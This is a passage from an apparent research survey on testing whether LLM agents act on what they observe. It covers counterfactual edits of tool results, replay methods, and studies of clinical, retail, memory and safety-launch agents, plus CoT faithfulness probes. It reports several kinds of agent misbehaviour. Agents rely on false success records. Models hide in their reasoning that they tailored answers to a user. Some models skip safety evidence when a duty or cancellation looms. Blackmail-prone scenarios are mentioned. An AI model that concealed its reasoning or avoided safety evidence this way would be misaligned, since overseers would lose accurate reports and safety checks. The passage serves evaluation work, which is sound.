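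The paraphrase should change about as much text as the real edit. On one triage question, the smaller model changed its answer 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. Changing "0 failed" to "3 failed" in a test report alters very little text. If the experimenter compared that edit with a complete rewrite of the passing report, the rewrite alone could have a large effect and hide a real response to the failures.

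These experiments used single questions rather than agents, and the patient's gender should not have affected the answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. An experimenter testing an agent usually expects a large effect too, because failing tests, for example, should affect a decision to ship. A large effect is easier to distinguish from the effect of a paraphrase.

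A similar check would be useful with agents. After editing the report, the experimenter can ask a copy of the agent whether the tests passed. If the copy answers yes, the agent missed or misread the edit. If it answers no and the original agent still ships the code, the agent could tell that the tests had failed but didn't act on that.

### When an edit changes nothing

If the deployment agent ships just as often with a failing report, the edit had no detectable effect. The agent may still have used the report. Like the refund agent with a bank statement, it may have the same information from another source, such as a green tick on the build page. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which edits the intermediate results that models use to reach an answer, finds that models respond differently depending on whether they can also reach the answer from the original input. The direction of the edit also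 matters, so an experimenter should test changing failing reports to passing ones too.

Experimenters can create this problem themselves by changing a fact in one place and leaving it in others. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts in simulated shopping and airline tasks. In one set of cases, the agent tried to change a flight reservation and the tool reported success, but the reservation stayed as it was. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation again. When the researchers altered that second record to agree with the false report, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false report rose from 47 of 56 to all 56. In the other nine runs, the unaltered record had evidently kept the agent from relying on the false report. An experimenter who had edited only the first result might have concluded that those agents ignored it.

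The experimenter has to check in each trajectory whether the agent saw the conflicting record before it acted, because the timing can vary from run to run. In the main set of runs, 101 agents relied on the false success message. Of these, 17 had already seen the unchanged reservation, so only they acted against evidence they had. Another 27 saw it only afterwards, and 57 never saw it. Three of the models ran the same cases repeatedly, and the timing changed between runs in 11 of the 89 combinations of case and model that He and colleagues could compare.

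An edit may also be too implausible to have its normal effect. If a report lists failures above a line that reads "all tests passed", an attentive agent has reason to distrust it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a related problem when they edited models' written reasoning in scenarios where the models tended to choose blackmail. Sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect when they were handwritten or taken from other runs, but much larger effects when the model itself generated them at that point. The comparison is loose because tool results come from outside the model, but an experimenter can reduce the risk of an implausible edit by using real output from a failing build.

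Implausible results can also make an agent look more dependent on evidence than it is. When Wang and colleagues returned the wrong part of the image at every call, a model called Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% accuracy on one benchmark. But the model often detected the mismatch and tried again, and it reached the call limit in 84.8% of runs, so part of the drop came from running out of calls before answering. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced an answer at the limit, so the loss of useful evidence probably contributed too.

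Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, also found that agents often make more tool calls when the results are corrupted. A deployment agent might run the tests again after receiving a report edited to show a failure. If it then receives the real, passing report, it has a good reason to ship. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether repeated calls return the edited report or the real one.

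Some effects are too small to change many decisions. If the probability of shipping falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the experimenter would need about 140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to the model's probabilities, the experimenter can measure the shift directly, although this works best when the decision is between a few fixed options.

In the image study, Qwen3-VL-8B had often settled on the right answer before it made a call. The correct answer already led by more than 0.95 before 64% of its calls. Those calls were redundant, since the content of the image added almost nothing, compared with an average of 0.55 in the rest. But an earlier decision justifies ignoring a result only if the result should not have mattered. The test is meant to catch an agent that is 99% likely to ship before it reads a report and still 97% likely to ship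 after reading that the tests failed.

Two observations may also affect an action only in combination. Suppose an agent holds a release only if both the test report and the security scan show a problem. If both are clean, editing one to show a problem has no effect, but editing both changes the decision from ship to hold. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides this joint effect between the two edits by averaging how much each one adds over every possible order. Here each edit adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5.

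Shah uses Shapley values to divide a failure among the steps that jointly caused it. In a test model with a known answer, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. Judging from the figures, each step went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both gives a failure rate of 0.3² = 9%, so keeping both bad choices raises the rate by 0.91, and each step's Shapley value is half of that, 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for another step that had no effect. Redrawing each step while keeping the other's bad choice would have given each a score of 0.70, for a total of 1.40, well above the actual effect of 0.91. The number of combinations doubles with every added step or observation, so the software samples a limited number of orders at random.

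### Finding the step behind one bad run

*Causal Agent Replay* looks for the cause of a particular failed run by resampling one step at a time and checking how often the outcome changes. But the agent also has to make every later choice again, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because the later step that really mattered may turn out differently.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how serious this can be with a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Step 1 is a retrieval and step 3 is a tool call that acts on it. Steps 0 and 2 do nothing. The first three steps are fair coin tosses. The tool call repeats the retrieval's value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

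*y* = 0.5 · *a*₁ + 0.5 · *a*₃.

In the run under investigation, the retrieval and the tool call both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval gives a 1 only half the time, which lowers the average outcome to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing step 0 also has an effect of −0.50, even though that step is useless, because the decisive retrieval comes later in the chain and is redrawn too.

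| Step | Total effect, later randomness redrawn | Total effect, later randomness fixed | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, does nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, does nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale separates them by reusing the original run's random numbers for all the later steps, a standard simulation technique called common random numbers. Redrawing step 0 then leaves the rest of the run unchanged, so its effect is exactly zero, while the retrieval's effect is still −0.50. A step's direct effect is its effect when the later actions themselves stay fixed. If the tool call stays at 1, redrawing the retrieval lowers the average outcome by only 0.25. The other 0.25 of the retrieval's total effect comes from changing the tool call. The direct effect relies on a somewhat artificial run, since the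 tool call would produce a 1 after a retrieval of 0 only one time in ten.

Even with later randomness fixed, an effect of exactly zero does not prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the random number causes the tool call to reverse the retrieval. If the experimenter keeps that number, the retrieval and the tool call always have opposite values, so the outcome is always 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is then zero, although its direct effect still has a size of 0.25. Something similar could happen in a real agent. In Mahale's example, a retrieval supports approval but also causes a later check to raise a flag.

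An effect of zero can also mean that the redrawn action was the same every time, in which case the test cannot measure the action's influence. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often the action changed before interpreting a zero. Replacing the observation avoids this problem because the experimenter does not have to wait for the agent to choose differently.

Shah handles the misleading early effects differently, by blaming the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. On Mahale's chain, this rule picked the tool call in all 60 trial runs, whereas the retrieval had the largest effect under common random numbers in 52 of them. Shah's rule finds the step at which the outcome was settled, but an investigator testing whether an agent neglected evidence needs to know whether the retrieval made a difference, even if the tool call came last.

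The comparison of 40 builds avoids most of these problems because it doesn't measure every run against a single original. On Mahale's chain, setting the retrieval to 1 in many fresh runs gives an average outcome of 0.95, and setting it to 0 gives 0.05. Setting step 0 to either value gives 0.50. Later randomness adds noise to both groups but does not favour either. However, the result describes how the agent tends to behave at that point and cannot show what caused a particular release.

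### Limits of rerunning an agent

Reusing random numbers is difficult with a language model because one different word changes the probabilities of everything that follows. In simulations that did not use a language model, Mahale compared sets of probabilities that differed by 18%. The best possible method of matching the draws produced the same choice from both sets 82% of the time. Reusing the random number did so from less than 1% to 63% of the time, depending on the number of options and how the probabilities were spread over them.

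Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable continuation, does not guarantee identical runs either. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix in software for running models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a random seed makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't prevent the rounding differences.

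*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. These close decisions are also the ones an edit is most likely to change, so the test is noisiest where it is otherwise most sensitive.

An experimenter can still compare averages without exact replay. Shah reports how often a replayed agent repeats its original action, and finds that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeated itself exactly. With a hosted model, the experimenter can alternate between the edited and unedited versions so that changes in server load or the model affect both. Mahale would also disregard any effect smaller than the variation between unedited replays.

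The first consequential action after the edit usually gives the clearest comparison, because runs soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. At each of the next three steps, the new and original runs had the same action in only 22% to 28% of pairs, and they were often on different pages. Some of this divergence might also occur between two unedited runs.

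Tools with real effects also make testing harder, because testers can't let an agent deploy faulty software hundreds of times. *Causal Agent Replay* works only with simulated tools. To find out whether an agent would deploy the software, testers can have the harness record the attempted call and stop the run before the call executes. Tests that continue past that call need a simulated environment or a copy of the real one.

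For replays of real systems, Mahale proposes that developers label each tool by whether it changes nothing, can safely run twice, has reversible effects or has unsafe ones. During a replay, the harness should block unsafe tools and record each blocked call. Without that record, the experimenter may lose runs without noticing. If the agent calls an unsafe tool more often after a failing report, for example, the remaining runs will misrepresent how it responds to failures.

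The outside world can also change between the original run and the replay. If an engineer has fixed the bug in the meantime, new tests will pass because of that fix, whatever the agent does. Mahale therefore wants logs to include the data each tool read, the time it read them, and how the software generated the random numbers for each step. Recording the random-number details takes no extra work if developers plan for it from the start, but they can't be added after the run.

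## Experiments that changed what agents were told

Medicine suits this kind of test because an expert can often say in advance how a change in a patient's record should change the treatment. For example, doctors give the drug trastuzumab to patients whose tumours have high levels of a protein called HER2. If an experimenter changes the test result in the chart to HER2-negative, a model that uses the result should stop recommending the drug.

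### Edited cancer charts

Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, made such edits to 224 cases of the kind discussed at tumour boards, where cancer specialists meet to agree on treatment. Half of the charts were longer than about 80,000 characters. The edits changed a biomarker such as HER2, added an earlier treatment that had failed, deleted biomarker results, added or removed an operation, or changed the stage of the cancer. Only five cases were suitable for a change of stage, so Turk drew no conclusions from those edits.

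Before testing any model, Turk wrote down how each edit should change the recommendations. A judging model then compared the recommendations for the original and edited charts. It gave 0 if nothing relevant had changed, 0.5 if the tested model acknowledged the new fact but kept its recommendations, and 1 if the recommendations changed as expected. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of these scores.

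Turk compared it with an existing score for coverage, which measures how well the recommendations match those of a panel of oncologists:

coverage = 0.6·*S* + 0.2·*T* + 0.15·(1 − *R*) + 0.05·*P*.

Here *S* is the share of treatments with clear consensus that the model recommended, *T* is the same share for treatments with tacit consensus, *R* is how often it recommended treatments the panel had rejected, and *P* is how plausible its other suggestions were. A model can do well on coverage by always proposing the usual treatment for each cancer. The last two columns of the table give sensitivity scores for the same 100 surgery edits, first when the model had the whole chart in its prompt and then when it had a tool for reading the chart.

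| Model | Coverage | Sensitivity, all edits | Surgery edits, chart in prompt | Surgery edits, chart read by tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.170 | 0.230 |

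Grok 4.20 came last on coverage and first on sensitivity, and all six models held different ranks on the two measures. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The models' ranks differ by 3, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 places, and the squares of these differences add up to 52, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 52) / (6 × 35) = −0.49.

With only six models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong 36% of the time, so the result doesn't show that models with better coverage tend to be less sensitive. Models with the same coverage can still differ in sensitivity, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, with sensitivity scores of 0.309 and 0.394.

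The type of edit made a larger difference. The six models scored between 0.58 and 0.87 when the edit added a failed earlier treatment to the chart, between 0.33 and 0.52 when it changed a biomarker, and between 0.23 and 0.41 when it removed biomarker results. For operations, no model scored above 0.172.

### An agent that read the chart and kept its plan

In the tool-using version, the agent started without the chart and could call a tool to read any of ten sections, so it saw the edit as an observation. The six models averaged 7.0 to 8.3 calls per case and opened the procedures section, which lists the operations, at similar rates. Five of the six scored higher than they had with the chart in the prompt, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050.

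GPT-5.4's average score did not change, but its mix of full and half credit shifted slightly. Full credit fell from 3% of cases with the chart in the prompt to none with the tool, while half credit rose from 4% to 10%. With the tool, the model therefore acknowledged the altered surgical history somewhat more often but never changed its recommendations in the way Turk expected. This is close to the definition of perfunctory gathering, if the edits should have changed the plan.

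Many of the edits may not have made medical sense. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 edited cases, and 37 were flagged as medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. These included 29 of the 49 surgery edits in the sample. Some edits, for example, added a curative operation to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that recognised this as a mistake in the record and kept its plan would score 0, the same as a model that ignored the record. Deletions could also be incomplete. Turk's program removed the entry for an operation, but the doctor's notes might still describe the patient as "post-op", which gave the model a good reason to believe the operation had taken place.

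The 20 surgery cases that nobody flagged also scored low, averaging 0.10 whether the judging model or the human reviewers scored them. Incoherent edits are therefore unlikely to fully explain the low scores. But only three of the 20 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the reviewers checked the version without tools.

All six agents faced the same faulty edits, so the faults alone don't explain why only GPT-5.4 failed to improve. It might have been better than the others at spotting impossible charts, in which case the most careful model would have received the lowest score. But GPT-5.4 also scored lowest on the biomarker edits, at 0.326, which makes this explanation less likely because the judging model agreed best with the human reviewers on those edits.

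The judging was also uneven. GPT-5.4 scored the other models, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stricter judge, scored GPT-5.4. When Turk had Opus rejudge all the results from the version without tools, the other models' scores fell by 4 to 7 points and the ranking stayed the same. The stricter judge can't explain why GPT-5.4 didn't improve, because Opus scored it in both versions.

The experiment also compared just one run on the original chart with one on the edited chart, and had no control in which the chart was reworded without changing its meaning. Requiring changes to go in the expected direction filters out some chance variation, but not all of it. The GPT-5.4 result is therefore a strong reason to repeat the test with coherent edits and several runs, but weaker evidence that the model disregards what it reads.

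### When the right answer is the old one

An edited chart describes a different patient, so the agent should choose a different treatment. If an experimenter instead plants an error while the facts stay the same, the agent should still reach its original answer. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes an experiment of this second kind. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each run, they replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that returned correct results.

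Suppose the question is which of two film directors was born first, and the altered result gives the wrong year for one of them. An agent that trusts this result will answer incorrectly unless it finds the right year on another page. An unchanged answer here means the agent recovered from the error. If an experimenter counted it as ignoring the evidence, the agents that handled the false result best would score lowest.

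The experiment covered 3,175 altered runs, with three models and six types of alteration. Agents reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, but in more than three in five of those cases (54.8% of judged runs) they did not say that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 reached the correct answer 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 71 to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually did not notice when it was wrong but well written.

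An agent that recovers silently may have searched again and relied on the second result without mentioning the conflict. It may also have ignored the tool result and answered from facts the model learned in training, many of which come from Wikipedia. In that case it would have ignored a true result too, so its recovery is neglect that happened to produce a correct answer. Questions about invented people and places would separate the two cases, since no model could answer them from memory.

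### The first action after a bad result

An agent's next action can show a reaction that does not appear in its final answer. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured such reactions in the retail tasks of τ²-bench. They replayed each task up to the point where the agent looks up an order, then replaced the order record with an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment method that did not belong to the customer.

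The model, Qwen3-8B, could use any of 16 tools or reply to the customer at that point. Xu and colleagues read the probability of each action directly, so they did not need repeated runs. In 31 of the 53 tasks, the model gave one action almost all the probability even with the true record. The table covers the other 22 tasks, where the probability was less concentrated.

| Altered result | Tasks | Most likely action changed |
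|---|---|---|
| Error message | 22 | 15 |
| False order status | 20 | 6 |
| False payment method | 16 | 0 |

Agents responded differently to error messages and false statuses. The error message raised the probability of reading the records again in 34 of the 53 tasks and lowered it in 2. Counting later steps as well, 16 of the 28 changes after an error message were to a tool that reads records, and 14 of these repeated the failed lookup. None of the 15 changes after a false status led to another check, and nine led to actions that alter the shop's records, such as changing an order.

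The agent evidently used the false status. A shop's policy allows different actions for pending and delivered orders, so a new status is a good reason to choose a different action if the status is true. The error message contained no facts about the order and was much safer, because the agent could tell that something was missing.

The zero for payment methods is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues compared only the names of the tools the model would call, not the details it would pass to them. If the agent made the same refund to the wrong card, this measure would show no change. The results also come from a single small model. Because the earlier steps in each run followed a prepared script, the results describe the model's immediate reaction rather than how it would have completed the task.

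### Calls that fail and come back

Retrying an order lookup after an error makes sense if the fault was temporary, but if the call itself contains a mistake, such as a misspelled tool name, it will fail again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, avoid repeating a faulty call after seeing it fail.

Gumaan wrote the faulty calls by making standard changes to correct ones, so that every model faced the same mistakes. The measurement compares the probability of writing the faulty call before and after the attempt and its error message appear in the context:

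*G* = log P(call | before the attempt) − log P(call | after the recorded failure).

*G* should be positive if the model learns from the error, but it was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always picked their most probable continuation, they would have written the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from zero for two of the models to 43% for the smallest.

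To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded. The neutral version produced 83% of the increase, so most of it came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it. Three of the models were more likely to repeat the call after a failure message than after a success message, one was less likely, and two showed no clear difference. This contrast alone doesn't prove neglect, because a call that has succeeded doesn't need repeating either. But all six models were more likely to write the call after reading that it had failed than if they had never seen it.

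In a second experiment, one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own actions in 24 tasks of up to six steps each. Of its failed calls, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed attempt from the history, the figure rose to 80%, which is about the maximum for such short runs because the first failure can't be a repeat. Keeping failures in the history helped the agent considerably here, which seems to contradict the first experiment.

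The two experiments differed in who made the mistake. In the first, Gumaan wrote the faulty calls, and the models were unlikely to make them on their own, so showing them a faulty call mostly gave them something to copy. In the second, the agent made the faulty call itself because it was the model's first choice. If the harness erased the failure, the agent faced the same situation and made the same choice again. So whether a recorded failure does harm depends partly on how likely the model was to make that mistake without seeing it.

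Within each family of models, the effect was also smaller in larger models. A line through Gumaan's results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure. We can't infer from models this small whether a frontier agent has this fault.

### Past experience, in full and in summary

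Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. These records may be raw, such as the complete trajectory of a successful run, or condensed into a few general lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered both kinds of record in four systems that use them.

The experimenters emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed lessons, damaged them, or replaced them with irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols. They then compared how often the agents completed their tasks.

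In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent using Qwen3-235B normally succeeded in 78.4% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when the experimenters replaced one set of its raw records with unrelated examples, but only to 77.6% when they replaced its condensed lessons with symbols. GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when they shuffled the steps in the records from its own earlier runs, while altering its lessons had small and inconsistent effects. On HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally scored 53, and scored between 47 and 56 with altered lessons.

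One possible explanation is that the raw examples drew attention away from the lessons. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate of an agent that carried out tasks on websites, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. The benefit evidently came more from having something in that part of the prompt than from the advice itself. Similarly, a tool call can help a model even when it returns the wrong part of an image.

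The damaged lessons are weaker evidence of neglect than the symbols. In the published example, the experimenters inserted error codes in a few places but left most of the words intact. An agent could still follow the lesson's advice to look up the exact name when search results were ambiguous.

The original lesson may not have been very useful either. A capable model would probably check an ambiguous name without advice, so it loses nothing by ignoring the lesson. This would also explain why larger models were no more sensitive to changes in their lessons, even though they wrote their own and presumably wrote better ones.

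Success rates can also hide cases where a lesson did affect the agent. In one task, a user asked how much money they would get back for a cancelled order. Without lessons, the agent opened the order and correctly answered $365.42. With lessons, it recalled advice not to open the details when a total was already visible, and gave the total of a different order, $2,126.32. The advice changed its actions for the worse. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use by changes in behaviour, but the average score would barely move if other lessons helped in other tasks and offset losses like this one.

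### Looking for a reason to stop

An agent can avoid evidence that conflicts with its plan by not looking for it. People sometimes avoid information that would oblige them to act, a behavior economists call strategic ignorance. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models do this too. In each scenario, the model had to decide whether to launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection, and could inspect the available safety evidence first.

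A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned none. Tafveez varied the stated chance that an inspection would find a problem, how serious such problems had been in the past, what the inspection cost, and how the evidence was presented. Each of four models went through all 900 scenarios five times. When the prompt offered a named safety report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

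Inspecting more often can lower a model's score, because an inspection can use up more points than it saves. Suppose that any problem would make the launch fail, and that the model halts whenever it finds one. If the chance of a problem is *p*, inspecting saves an average of 150*p* points before the deduction for the inspection itself. That is 15 points when the chance is 10%, 60 when it is 40%, and 105 when it is 70%. In most scenarios, the inspection deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. Under these assumptions, a model should skip a 30-point inspection when the chance of a problem is 10%, and inspect when it is 70%.

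The models responded much less to the chance of a problem than this calculation suggests they should. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate from 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5, from 60% to 81% for Sonnet and from 40% to 53% for o3. They responded far more to how serious past problems had been. o3 inspected 89% of the time when past problems had been serious and 15% of the time when they had been negligible, such as a mislabelled setting in a document. This is sensible, since a mislabelled setting would not make the launch fail. Opus inspected 85% of the time even when past problems had been negligible, although the report was unlikely to contain anything that should stop the launch.

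To test for strategic ignorance, Tafveez used 50 scenarios in which inspecting evidence might create a duty to fix any problems found. All four models always inspected the evidence when it was free and created no duty. Adding a duty, with a warning that the project might be delayed or cancelled, reduced the inspection rate to 40% for o3 and 90% for Sonnet but left the other two at 100%. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty, o3 recovered to 86% and Sonnet to 96%, which suggests that the threat caused most of the drop in both models.

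A price was a much stronger deterrent. When the evidence cost 60 points and created no duty, GPT-5.5 inspected 33% of the time, o3 18%, Opus 72% and Sonnet 32%. Adding the duty and the threat of cancellation to this price raised the rate to 55% for GPT-5.5 and 96% for Opus, whereas strategic ignorance would have lowered these rates. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may have made the inspection seem like a required procedure. Many of the 50 scenarios were ones where models had previously been reluctant to inspect, so these rates may not be typical.

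Once the models had the evidence, they usually acted on it. When the finding warranted a halt, Opus and Sonnet always halted, GPT-5.5 halted in 93.8% of cases, and o3 halted in 88.0%. When the finding was negligible, the models usually went ahead. Part of this pattern might come from the earlier hint about severity, which always matched the finding. But Tafveez also edited the finding in cases where a model had launched the system, in full or with a partial fix, to make the problem harder to manage. All four models then halted every time.

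The models' decisions depended on the evidence more clearly here than in the oncology study, perhaps because the task was much easier. The finding was a short description of one problem, and the model could only halt, proceed or apply a partial fix. An agent at work may have to find the problem in a long report and recognise, without being told, that it is a reason to stop.

### Task, model and type of edit

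In these experiments, agents' actions depended on what they read, but unevenly. No model ignored everything it read. Even GPT-5.4, which had the lowest overall score in the oncology study, scored 0.58 when a chart showed that an earlier treatment had failed. Lin and colleagues found the same partial dependence in SafeActBench, where contradicting a decisive record made agents much less likely to act but did not always stop them.

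In the oncology study, the type of edit mattered more than the model. Each model's scores differed by 0.54 to 0.70 between its best and worst types of edit, excluding changes of stage. For any one type of edit, scores differed by at most 0.29 between models. Some of the variation between types of edit is due to the scoring rules, which were harder to satisfy for operations, and to the incoherent surgery edits. Even so, an operator can't use a model's sensitivity to one kind of evidence to predict its sensitivity to another.

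The effect of altering records depends on the task, because some tasks can be done without the evidence. Zhao and colleagues also tried their alterations on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Qwen3-32B got 62 out of 100 right with its records intact and 63 to 65 with either kind of record altered. It could evidently rely on what it had learned in training. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, for single answers, outside evidence can help a model whose own answer is weakly supported but can also overturn a correct, well-supported one.

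Where the evidence appears also matters. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared agents that saw a simulation's report inline with agents that had to retrieve it. GPT-5.2 answered 71% of questions correctly with the report inline and 62% when it had to retrieve it. When GPT-5.4 had to retrieve the report, it skipped it in about four in ten runs, but its overall accuracy did not fall. In one set of questions that asked for a number, it received no part of the report on 97 of 145 items and read another file of its own each time. A test that edited only the report would have missed the evidence these agents used instead. However, a review of 55 GPT-5.4 errors found 12 in which the agent's output contained the right value but the agent had not used it.

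None of these experiments tested a model released since September 2026, but *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) describes how one such model, GPT-6 Astra, revised its judgements while following written directions through buildings. The researchers traced 75 occasions on which it reviewed an uncertain judgement and sought further images. It reached a conclusion that the saved images supported in 48 cases (64%) and remained uncertain in 22. The researchers could not assess the other five. However, the software scheduled these reviews, and nobody altered the images to test whether Astra's conclusions would change.

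## What reasoning traces and model internals show

Suppose a deployment agent ships just as often after a failing test report as after a passing one. This shows that the report made no difference, but not why. The model may have misread the report, lost the information before deciding, or understood the failure and shipped anyway. A shorter report could prevent a misreading, but it wouldn't help an agent that understood the failure and didn't act on it. To tell these cases apart, researchers study the reasoning that many models write before they act, and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

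### What an agent's own account leaves out

If an agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, never mentions the failing test, an auditor might conclude that the agent missed it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...*, tested whether models acknowledge in their reasoning that such material influenced them. They asked 15 models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied emails, notes or a profile that revealed the user's leanings. They put the same text in the user's message in some runs and in a tool result in others. When an answer followed the user's leanings, they checked whether the model had written in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer.

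All 15 models stated the decision to follow the user's leanings less often when the material came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Across all runs that contained such material, Gema and colleagues also found that every model more often followed the user's leanings without stating the decision in its reasoning when the material was a tool result. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation, because each of the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the leanings correctly more than 80% of the time. Some answers may have matched the user's leanings by coincidence, although Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm stance without the material.

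Macar and colleagues found that a hint can gradually shift a model's reasoning without appearing in it, and that the shift persists after the experimenters remove the hint. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model ignored an observation just because its reasoning doesn't mention it. Nor can the auditor conclude that a model used an observation because it mentioned it, as the example of the routine refund agent showed.

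### Reading a fact from the activations

Researchers can look for information in a model's activations without relying on the agent's account. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a fact from the activations. To learn whether a model has detected that a step failed, they collect activations from many successful and failed steps, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

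Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, probed decision models, which some agents use for small repeated choices such as whether to stop or continue. A decision model takes in the goal, the agent's record of its own actions and the current observation, and returns a probability for each option without writing any reasoning. The record can be wrong, because agents often write it before checking whether an action worked. In one case, according to the record, the agent had tapped the Wi-Fi switch and completed the task, but the screen showed Wi-Fi was off. The decision model gave stopping a probability of 0.65.

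The researchers built such conflicts from phone screens, ALFWorld's household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They tested four models in all three settings. After a failed step that the record described as a success, the models still stopped, moved on, or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. For one model, decider-4b, adding a failed attempt to the phone's log roughly tripled the probability of declaring the task complete. Changing the screen to show that the step had worked raised that probability by only about 5%.

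The researchers could also read the activations of three of the four models, and probes often detected failures that were not evident from the output. They compared the two using AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen successful step above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among phone cases whose records all reported success, AUROC was 0.51 to 0.61 for the models' outputs and 0.74 to 0.79 for the probes.

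In the other two settings, the probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that saw only the input text, because failures there left obvious traces such as the phrase "Nothing happens". Those perfect scores show only that the fact was easy to find. On phones, the text classifier scored 0.59 across all cases, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes, so the models had extracted information from the screens that the wording alone did not reveal.

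To trace what influenced the output, the researchers used activation patching, copying activations from one version of a case into another, one layer at a time. By about the middle layers, information from the observation had reached the position where the model answers, but the record had more influence in the last layers. So in these models, the record often overrode evidence that had already reached that position. However, the researchers built the failures themselves. The models also answered in a single pass, so they could not reason about the conflict first, and agents that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

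### Dividing a bad choice into two parts

Okcu and colleagues studied a small model that does reason, gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At every step, it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analyzed 3,194 decisions from 200 trajectories.

Probes estimated the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each position. They assumed that the model tends to move to positions it values more, then found the values that made its actual moves most probable.

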